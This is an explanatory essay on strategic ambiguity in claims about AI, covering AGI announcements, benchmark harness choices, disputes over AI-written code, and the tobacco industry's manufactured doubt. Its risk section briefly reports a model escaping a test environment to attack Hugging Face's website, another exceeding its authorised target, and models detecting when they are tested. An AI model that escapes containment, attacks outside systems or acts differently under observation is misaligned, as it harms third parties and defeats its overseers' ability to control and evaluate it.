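# Strategic ambiguity in public claims about AI capabilities and risks

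## Who makes claims about AI, and what the claims rest on

Companies, investors, officials, academics and campaigners make public claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and how much harm they could cause. Many of these claims have more than one reasonable reading, sometimes because nobody knows the answer yet. When the speaker gains from leaving the readings open, the ambiguity is called strategic, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Telling these situations apart takes some knowledge of who is speaking and what evidence such claims usually rest on.

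In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a new model (the trained program that a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI usually means a system about as intelligent as a human. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived.

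In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge whether it had arrived. The consultancy Forrester accepted that it had in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and complained that independent judges keep moving the threshold toward superintelligence.

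Much of this quarrel was about what "AGI" means. OpenAI has used at least two definitions: systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and systems "generally smarter than humans". Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, recalls that in March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test he did not mention in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

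Doubts about the word are no reason to think the systems are weak. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an old conjecture that certain computing problems must take exponentially longer as they grow. Current models also operate ordinary software on their own and find previously unknown security flaws, so a sceptical remark that was fair in 2024 may now be false.

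### Developers, boosters and critics

Good test results help developers, the companies that build the models, win customers and hire engineers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, adds that OpenAI would like a reputation for the best models before a possible stock market listing in 2027. A developer that promises too much disappoints its customers, while one that speaks frankly about danger may bring regulation on itself, although a warning about a model also implies that the model is powerful.

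Boosters promote AI but do not necessarily build it. They include investors, officials, lobbyists, commentators, and suppliers such as Nvidia. After Huang's post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing AI critic, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which he plainly does. But Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the market was responding to Astra, which had put OpenAI back in the lead. So a speaker's interest in a claim does not guarantee a reward for making it, nor does it make the claim false. Huang has also dismissed fears about AI as "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*), a position that, like declaring AGI, suits a company that sells chips.

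Critics argue publicly that AI is weaker, more harmful or more dangerous than its makers say, but they agree on very little else. Marcus thinks the industry overstates what its systems can do, while a whistleblower from Anthropic warned in September that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. Critics gain attention, standing and influence over law when people believe them, and lose standing when their predictions fail. They also have a stake in how terms are defined. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten tests for AGI that is used in a bet. One test is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do.

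AI developers and the people who warn about AI are overlapping groups. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, called for a slowdown in September 2026.

Users want to know whether an AI tool will do their work, investors whether it will earn money, legislators whether to act, and researchers how one system compares with another. Most of these audiences get claims about AI from journalists. OpenAI sent Fortune and other outlets a draft of the Astra announcement, including test scores, before publishing it.

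### What capability claims rest on

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do. The usual evidence for one is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Brockman cited the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in support of Astra. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it set the human standard at the median number of moves among those who finished.

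OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

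The announcement compares the two models under different conditions. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, while a footnote mentions the changed settings for Astra. OpenAI knew how much these settings mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about the same two settings on Sol. The Next Web admits that it had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain.

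ARC Prize uses one of Astra's scores to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Neither score is wrong, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell which kind it is.

The harness is one of many conditions that can affect a model's score. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a cap on response length can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, and two programs for extracting answers can give different scores to the same text. A result should therefore come with the length limit, the extraction rule, the prompt, the exact version of the model and the statistical uncertainty. Researchers themselves often leave out the uncertainty. A review by Bean and colleagues, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), examined 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty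 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Real work is messier than a benchmark, with vague instructions and changing surroundings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates a model's average performance from the best anyone can get from it. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. That is the right figure for an official worried about what skilled users could do with a model, but a customer would rather know the typical result.

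The largest inference is from a score to a general quality such as intelligence. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, insist on separating observable performance from claims about underlying capacities. ARC Prize kept the two separate when it described Astra as a step change. It noted that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals, and wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

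The model tested may also differ from the model on sale. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may respond slightly differently. The difference is large in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, with its production safeguards off. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the version for ordinary customers refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". The claim that Astra can write working attacks is therefore true of the model in the laboratory but not of the product, unless someone defeats the safeguards. Meta earlier denied that it had raised the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version, but Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

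For most tests of a released model, the fullest public record is the system card, in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes unfavorable findings, among them that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. It also has a dated log of changes, including a correction to health scores after OpenAI found a misconfigured test. Still, the developer picks the tests and writes the text. When the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked up OpenAI's internal benchmark for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), they found "barely any details about the evaluation", and OpenAI had not even given the number of test items.

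### What risk claims rest on

A risk claim is a statement about the harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, or how well someone has prevented it. The evidence for such claims tends to be thinner, because the harm often has not happened.

Developers test models for dangerous abilities against thresholds set in advance. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Other tests are inconclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" means only that the tests were not good enough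 to decide, though some readers take it to mean that the tests found a danger and others that they found none.

Test results can make a model look less capable or better behaved than it is. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's caution that scores may understate its models' ability because they refuse some of the dangerous tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

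Incidents are firmer evidence. AFP's *Has AI become too powerful to control?* (2026) centres on an incident in July 2026, when an advanced OpenAI model escaped from a sealed-off test environment and attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single incident proves that such a breach can happen, but not how often it would. OpenAI then built a test modelled on the breach. Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The launch announcement presents this as a reason to trust Astra with more. Six days later OpenAI expanded the system card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, so anyone who read only the announcement got a stronger reassurance.

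Forecasts are even harder to test. Nobody can check today, for example, whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and most forecasts in public debate fit within that range.

The remaining basis for claims is expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues pooled the judgement of more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and declined to recommend policies. In public argument, experts usually appear one at a time. In the dispute Martindale describes, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slowdown, while the US president, Chinese authorities and Huang dismissed the fears. Someone with no technical training could find an authority for either view.

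### Why outsiders often cannot check

Outsiders can check many claims about a model once it is on sale. ARC Prize, for example, ran Astra itself, at a cost of about $26,000 for its best run on the standard harness. Claims are harder to check when they depend on information the developer keeps private. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes, lists seven sources of imbalance between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them, including access to the model, internal documents, usage logs, technical expertise and the infrastructure for running tests.

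Claims about models that stay inside the company are the hardest for outsiders to check. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Under some laws, a regulator needs facts about a model to show that it has authority over the developer, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so the public cannot run its own tests on that model.

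Government testing helps outsiders only if they can see what it involved. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government before release, under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public. When Forlini and other reporters pressed Brockman on how the review worked, he declined to elaborate, saying he did not want to misstate anything.

There is some evidence that the gap has widened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly rating of how much developers disclose, gave an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the index changed its criteria that year. The index also rated several companies for the first time, so the 18-point drop is a poor measure of how much any one company's habits changed. The new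 criteria may explain part of Meta's fall from 60 to 31, but probably not all of a drop that large.

### Honest uncertainty and useful confusion

Much of the confusion is honest. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers must either act early on weak evidence or wait and leave society exposed. Test scores are also noisy. On launch day, OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for Astra from 4.2% to 2%, then later changed it back. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such shifts are normal around a launch, when versions and settings are still changing. Some of OpenAI's other revisions that day favoured Anthropic. Forlini's evidence shows that OpenAI changed figures without telling readers, but not that it planned to mislead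 them.

Developers can have honest reasons for withholding information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that they may publish less about their systems because criminals could use the details to break the safeguards.

To separate the cases, it helps to ask whether the speaker already has the missing fact and could easily state it. Nobody knows whether Astra will stay within its limits in every setting, and OpenAI says so. But OpenAI does know how many items its hallucination test contains, and publishing that number seems unlikely to help a criminal. Even so, the omission may be carelessness. A speaker with a stake in the matter can also exploit doubt that already exists, as tobacco companies did with the early science of smoking.

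The ambiguity in Brockman's remark about AGI was only partly avoidable. No agreed definition of AGI exists, so he could not have settled the general question. But OpenAI's charter defines the term, and he could have said whether Astra meets that definition.

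## What strategic ambiguity is

Brockman's remark about AGI looks like strategic ambiguity, which is wording that the speaker benefits from leaving open to interpretation. Many harmless remarks at work look like it too, and the scholar who brought the term into the study of organisations was mostly defending remarks of that kind.

### Eisenberg's defence of unclear managers

In 1984, when most teachers of organisational communication recommended clarity, Eric Eisenberg argued that people in organisations have several goals at once, often conflicting, and that an unclear message can serve them better than a clear one. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) describes three purposes he had in mind. Ambiguity lets people who disagree speak "with one voice", because they can agree on an abstraction and each fill in the details. It makes change easier, since staff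 can feel some continuity while the goals shift. It also protects people who already have credibility or power, because a manager who says something unclear can later disown any interpretation that causes trouble.

In Eisenberg's view, ambiguity depends on the speaker, the message and the listener together, so even a very detailed message can be ambiguous. Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is reported to one decimal place but means little to a reader who does not know which harness produced it.

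Ambiguity also differs from uncertainty. Following the organisation theorists James March and Karl Weick, Cappellaro and colleagues describe uncertainty as a lack of information, which more facts can reduce, and ambiguity as a confusing plurality of meanings. More tests of Astra would reduce uncertainty about what it can do, but they would not settle whether it is AGI until people agreed on what the term means.

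### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

Linguists use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for expressions with separate meanings, such as "bank". A vague expression, such as "tall", has one meaning with no sharp boundary, so nobody can say at exactly what height a person becomes tall. A general expression has one meaning that leaves details out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "uncle", which covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother. Kennedy notes in *Ambiguity and Vagueness* that people often discuss ambiguity and vagueness together, although their essential features differ.

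Claims about AI can be ambiguous, vague or general. "GPT-5 found a solution" is ambiguous because "found" can mean discovered or looked up. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is vague because nobody has said whether "most" means 51% or 95%. "AI wrote this program" is general because it covers cases where a person designed the program, corrected it or merely asked for it.

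A speaker can benefit from ambiguity, vagueness or generality, so strategic ambiguity in the wide sense includes all three. The distinction matters when someone asks for clarification, because the speaker has to choose a sense for an ambiguous word, set a threshold for a vague one, and add detail to a general one. Asking OpenAI to define AGI helps very little if its definition is vague.

### Glosslighting

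LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni apply similar ideas to AI in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). A word is polysemous when it has several related senses. They consider polysemy innocent in most speech, but call it strategic when someone exploits it for rhetorical, financial or ideological gain. They name one form, which they see throughout AI, "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, benefits from its everyday sense, and falls back on the technical sense when challenged.

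"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday use, an agent deliberates and acts on its own initiative. To an engineer, an "agentic" AI system is a loop in which a program prompts a model for text, carries out any instructions in it, stores the results and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Another example is "reasoning". In their paper on chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer), Wei and others leave open whether the model "actually" reasons, but the paper's title is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

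The complaint goes back at least to the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", such as a programmer's habit of naming a procedure UNDERSTAND. He suggested that the programmer name it G0034 instead and then try to convince someone that it understood anything.

LaCroix and colleagues treat the narrow, technical description of an "agent" as accurate and the everyday sense as inflated. That view has become harder to defend. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's website was still, technically, a loop, but the everyday sense of "agent" would have prepared someone better for the event than the technical one.

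Critics can also use ambiguity to understate what AI can do. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair technical account of how a language model produces text. In everyday speech, it suggests that the model is just guessing, which leaves listeners unprepared for a model that disproves the exponential time hypothesis. If challenged, the critic can reply that the phrase only described the mechanism.

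### Does the speaker have to mean it?

Eisenberg wrote mainly about people who use ambiguity on purpose, though he allowed that they may create it by accident and then exploit it. LaCroix and colleagues first define strategic ambiguity as requiring the speaker to intend both senses, but later require only that the misleading effect be foreseeable and that institutions reward the wording.

They have several reasons. A researcher may sincerely believe one reading of a term while the public takes another, and that sincerity doesn't make the public any less mistaken. Terms also pass from papers to press releases to headlines, so often no single person chose the misleading sense. LaCroix and colleagues compare this to dogwhistles, coded political phrases such as "inner city", which people repeat without knowing the code. If a misreading is predictable and avoidable, they regard continuing to use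 the word as "wilful disregard", and think that scare quotes and footnotes do not excuse it. A practical reason is that outsiders can see a speaker's words and their effects but rarely the speaker's motives.

Dropping intent from the definition has considerable drawbacks, though. The same label then applies to a student who picked up "hallucination" from a textbook and to an executive who chose a word after learning that customers misread it. A polite correction might be enough for the student but probably not for the executive. The definition also becomes very broad. LaCroix and colleagues add "language model", "bias", "planning" and "trustworthiness" to their list, and almost any everyday word with a technical use in AI would qualify. Even "glosslighting" qualifies, because most readers hear an accusation of deliberate manipulation in it, while a footnote explains that philosophers and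 psychologists do not think gaslighting has to be intentional.

It seems better to leave intent out of the definition and to treat what the speaker knew as a separate question. That question needs its own evidence, such as internal documents or corrections the speaker ignored.

### What loose words are good for

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast organisation scholars who see ambiguity as a problem that nobody can fix with others who see it as a resource for groups whose aims differ and often go unstated. In a later study of a business school's plan to internationalise, *Shaping Strategic Action Through the Rhetorical Construction and Exploitation of Ambiguity*, the same three researchers found that some people appealed to common values to invite colleagues to join in, while others did so to protect their own interests. A call for a "slowdown" in AI works in much the same way.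 People can all sign it even if they would disagree about how long the slowdown should last and how to enforce it, or if they hope it never happens.

New fields need loose words for a different reason, because researchers have to name things before they understand them. LaCroix and colleagues grant that a science normally begins with inexact everyday terms and sharpens them later. They also give an example of a useful metaphor. Behaviourist psychology's language of reward and learning influenced the design of learning algorithms, which neuroscientists later used to explain what dopamine neurons do. But LaCroix and colleagues argue that until the 1990s such language circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits, whereas now the public hears it too. This is a good argument against certain uses of a word, but not against the word itself. For example, "agent" can mislead readers of a prospectus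 even if it is harmless in a seminar.

Cappellaro and colleagues cite Pontikes, who argues that ambiguous market labels confuse consumers but can appeal to venture capitalists because they expect to help make the market.

### A test with four conditions

A useful test should catch the misleading cases without condemning every slogan and metaphor. A claim is strategically ambiguous when all of these hold:

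1. It has at least two readings that a sensible listener could adopt, and checking them takes different evidence.
2. Different audiences do adopt different readings.
3. The speaker gains when people adopt the stronger reading, and can retreat to the weaker one when someone objects.
4. The speaker could settle the matter cheaply, with a few words or a number already to hand, and does not.

The two readings must require different evidence, which rules out quibbles between readings that the same test would confirm. Clarifying must also be easy, which excludes people who do not know the answer and people speaking off the cuff, the latter at least until someone tells them about the misunderstanding.

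"Hallucination" probably fails this test, although LaCroix and colleagues treat it as a central example. The word has two senses, and audiences do confuse them. But a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to name its errors after a psychiatric symptom, and a system card that reports a hallucination rate can define exactly what it counts. "Reasoning" in the title of a research paper is a better example, because the stronger reading attracts attention and the text already contains a weaker one to fall back on.

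### Lying, hinting and sales talk

A liar asserts something they believe is false. For example, a company lies if it tells customers that no employee reads their chats while it pays a team to read them, because no other interpretation of the statement would make it true.

Paltering means misleading people with true statements. Suppose a salesperson knows that a chatbot has leaked data but that no customer has discovered the leak. When a customer asks whether the chatbot has ever leaked data, the salesperson answers that no customer has ever complained of a leak. The answer is true and has only one meaning, but the customer wrongly infers from it that there has been no leak.

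In insinuation, the speaker leaves the risky message unstated for listeners to infer. LaCroix and colleagues recall that George W. Bush used to cite the Dred Scott case, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans, as a wrong Supreme Court decision. The remark let some listeners infer that he would overturn the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*, which he had not mentioned.

Puffery is praise too vague to check, such as "our most magical assistant yet". Courts treat it more leniently than factual claims. A strategically ambiguous claim, by contrast, has at least one reading that someone could check.

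Strategic ambiguity differs from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. An executive who announces that a product will revolutionise cancer care because a slide says so, without knowing or wondering whether anyone has tried it on a patient, is bullshitting in this sense. A speaker can be strategically ambiguous while caring a great deal about the truth, and the most careful speakers may be the best at it.

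Strategic ambiguity is most closely related to the motte-and-bailey move, in which an arguer makes an attractive but weak claim and, when challenged, retreats to one that is easier to defend. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the move after a type of castle with a weakly defended courtyard (the bailey) and a tower (the motte). For example, a critic might write that chatbots are useless and, on meeting people who use them every day, insist that the point was only that chatbots make mistakes. A listener with a transcript can catch this swap because the two claims are different statements. In strategic ambiguity, the same sentence can be read as either claim.

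### "AGI" in a charter, a contract and a press call

The vagueness of OpenAI's charter did little harm while AGI seemed far off. It mattered more in the company's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

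Profit is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on how many people subscribe and whether the maker charges for the model. Still, the contract is evidence that the parties could define the word precisely when a great deal of money depended on it.

OpenAI's executives have used "AGI" more loosely in public. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". When Brockman made his remark in September 2026, "AGI" could mean the charter's definition, the contract's, or a machine about as clever as a person, and evidence for one would not establish the others. Forrester agreed that AGI had arrived, but Toby Walsh did not. OpenAI benefited from newspaper coverage that treated the launch as the beginning of an era, while Brockman could retreat from the claim because he had stated it only as a personal belief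 and left the verdict to users. He could have said in one sentence how Astra compared with the charter's definition, or that nobody could tell. The remark therefore meets all four conditions, although nothing public shows that he chose the wording to mislead.

The same test applies to anyone who claims that AGI is nowhere near without saying what would count as AGI, because a critic can move the threshold as easily as a company can.

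### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher reported that he and a colleague, using GPT-5, had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had located papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

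The researcher's wording could mean that GPT-5 looked up a solution or that it discovered one. Checking the first reading requires finding the old paper, while checking the second requires establishing that no such paper exists. OpenAI stood to gain from the second reading, and adding "in published papers" would have ruled it out.

Weil's version, by contrast, was false on either reading of "found", because other mathematicians had already solved the "previously unsolved" problems. It grew out of an ambiguous statement and was probably a misunderstanding, since he withdrew it quickly. Searching a scattered literature that well was a real achievement, but the exaggeration overshadowed it. A year later, models were settling famous open conjectures, so anyone reading the old claim now needs its date as much as its exact wording.

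### Who writes 90% of the code

In March 2025 an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about AI and jobs. He expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify the design. He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be all the code produced, and one of its photo captions dropped the "may". After the six months had passed, The Information also recalled a forecast about "all code".

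In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that he meant many teams, "not uniformly".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed this. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. Counting everything useful, including scripts that are run once and thrown away, would bring the share nearer to 90%. Redwood also noted that people often misquote Amodei, and that a careful listener to the whole exchange could have come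 close to the truth. It worried that criticism like its own would discourage executives from making forecasts.

Anthropic has since published several more figures. In January 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), the company said Claude wrote more than 90% of the software behind new versions of Claude. In mid-2026, as The Decoder reported, it gave separate figures for production code (over 80%) and for all code, including scripts and experiments (over 90%). According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), the company estimated in September that Claude took part in more than 90% of its research and development but reached "AL4", a level at which it leads the work under human supervision, in only 26% of tasks. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos*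 (2026), a news agency report, made the stronger claim that Claude did the 26% by itself.

In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the figure as 90% of Claude's own code, which is a narrower category than the company's code.

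| What the percentage could measure | Figures | What a high figure would imply |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | None from Anthropic | A whole occupation has changed |
| Lines merged into Anthropic's shared code | Redwood Research: about 50% in October 2025. The Decoder: over 80% in mid-2026 | AI writes most of the code that the company keeps |
| All Anthropic code, with throwaway scripts | Redwood Research: nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025. The Decoder: over 90% in mid-2026 | Staff use AI freely, sometimes for code that nobody would otherwise have written |
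| "Contributions" at Anthropic | Montoro: over 90% in September 2026 | Unclear without a definition, since one contribution could be ten lines or ten thousand |
| Research and development that Claude leads | iProfesional: 26% in September 2026 | Anthropic is close to automating its research |
| Working time that AI saves | Redwood Research: a guess of less than double the productivity, even at 90% of code | Engineers finish projects much faster |

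The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of time it saves. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI takes over 90% of the coding, 73% of the week's work remains, so the engineer can get about 1.4 times as much done.

Montoro also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the 2024 level was 100 lines a day, when people still wrote nearly all of it, the new level is at least 4,500. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, people would be writing 450 lines a day, more than four times what they wrote before, even though Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review. If people still write 100 lines, Claude's share is about 98%. So either "over 90%" is a large understatement, or contributions aren't measured in lines. The Decoder's figure for the second quarter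 of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level, so either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months or Anthropic changed what it counts.

The March 2025 forecast was a loose answer in a live interview, which is hardly strategic on its own. The case for calling it strategic is stronger for that autumn, when Amodei said the forecast had come true but explained only when Benioff pressed him that he meant it in a narrower sense than the press had reported. Redwood had asked for something that would take little effort, a number in a system card with an account of what it included. Anthropic's mid-2026 figures provided much of that.

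The October 2026 filing, which has to persuade investors, went back to giving a single percentage without defining it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core of the business plan as AI that improves AI. A high share of code written by Anthropic's own AI makes that plan sound well advanced. Almost any way of counting Anthropic's code now probably gives a figure above 90%, so the old dispute about lines and scripts matters much less. How much of the work that code represents matters more to an investor, and the 26% is a better guide to that than the 90%.

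## How historians show that ignorance was manufactured

An executive can make a claim that has two meanings without noticing the second, so the wording alone does not show what the executive knew. Showing that takes other evidence, such as what the executive had read, paid for and said in private. Historians have gathered such evidence most thoroughly about the tobacco industry, and a small field of study has grown out of their work.

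Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance and doubt. The historian of science Robert Proctor introduced the idea in 1992, after asking the linguist Iain Boal to coin a word for it. Proctor set out a programme for the field in the opening chapter of *Agnotology* (2008), which he edited with Londa Schiebinger.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Proctor complains that scholars usually treat ignorance as a gap that research has not yet filled. Some ignorance is of this kind, which Proctor calls a "native state". For example, nobody knows what came before the Big Bang, though not because anyone kept it from us. Scientists like this kind of ignorance because it gives them something to work on.

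Other ignorance comes from choices about where to look. European ships brought quinine home from the colonies, but not the knowledge of plants that women there used to prevent or end pregnancies. Governments wanted larger populations, so they had little interest in such plants. Proctor thinks it possible that nobody ever decided to suppress the knowledge. It was still lost to Europe, and knowledge neglected in this way can disappear for good.

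People can also create or maintain ignorance deliberately. Trade secrets are a mild example. Proctor does not think that all deliberate ignorance is bad, since courts keep jurors from learning certain things so that they will judge fairly, and privacy laws limit what governments can know about their citizens. He also admits that his distinctions are somewhat arbitrary, and that deliberate and careless neglect are often hard to tell apart.

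Ignorance is manufactured, in the sense that matters for public claims, when people remain ignorant because someone's actions keep available knowledge from them. Anyone who alleges this has to show both that the knowledge existed and that someone's actions kept it from people. A company that never studied whether its product was dangerous may have profited from ignorance, but it had no knowledge to withhold.

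### How the tobacco companies sold doubt

In 1953 Ernest Wynder and his colleagues at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York showed that tobacco tar painted on the skin of mice caused fatal cancers, and major American magazines spread the news. On 15 December the presidents of four tobacco companies met John Hill, founder of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, at the city's Plaza Hotel. According to *To Know or Better Not to* (2017), by the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto, Hill advised the companies to present themselves as friends of science and call for more research rather than attack the findings directly.

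In early 1954, tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. They promised to pay for research on smoking and health, and stressed that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused disease. More than half of the committee's first-year budget went to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

The committee paid for a great deal of respectable science, but most of it was not about smoking. It funded work on heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones and nervous tension as possible causes of cancer and heart disease, and lawyers screened the applications first. Alton Ochsner, a well-known chest surgeon, noticed the omission as soon as the committee announced its first grants. He wrote in 1954 that it had apparently excluded the critical question of how to make smoking less deadly. Proctor argues that the grants were still useful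 to the companies because they could say that they were studying the problem.

The industry also sent hundreds of thousands of doctors a monthly newsletter. It blamed lung cancer on viruses, air pollution and bird keeping, and one headline was "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". In 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote the memo that historians now quote most often. "Doubt is our product," the writer said, because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind.

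That memo is strong evidence of what one company was thinking in 1969. It is weaker evidence about 1953, for which historians rely on the records of Hill's campaign and the pattern of the grants. The effect on smokers is even harder to establish. In 1966, two years after the US Surgeon General officially concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a Harris poll found that fewer than half of adults considered it a "major" cause. The industry surely contributed to that, but smokers also had their own reasons for not wanting to know, and a single poll cannot separate the two influences.

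In court, the tobacco companies later argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also argued that scientists had not yet proved the danger, so the companies had had no duty to warn anyone. These arguments seem to contradict each other, and are compatible only if "known" means commonly believed rather than scientifically proved.

### Five ordinary practices put to another use

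Fernández Pinto sorts the campaign into five strategies, each of which uses a routine scientific practice for a commercial purpose.

| Strategy | What scientists normally do | What the tobacco industry did |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise uncertainty | Report how sure they are of a result | Called for more research however much evidence came in |
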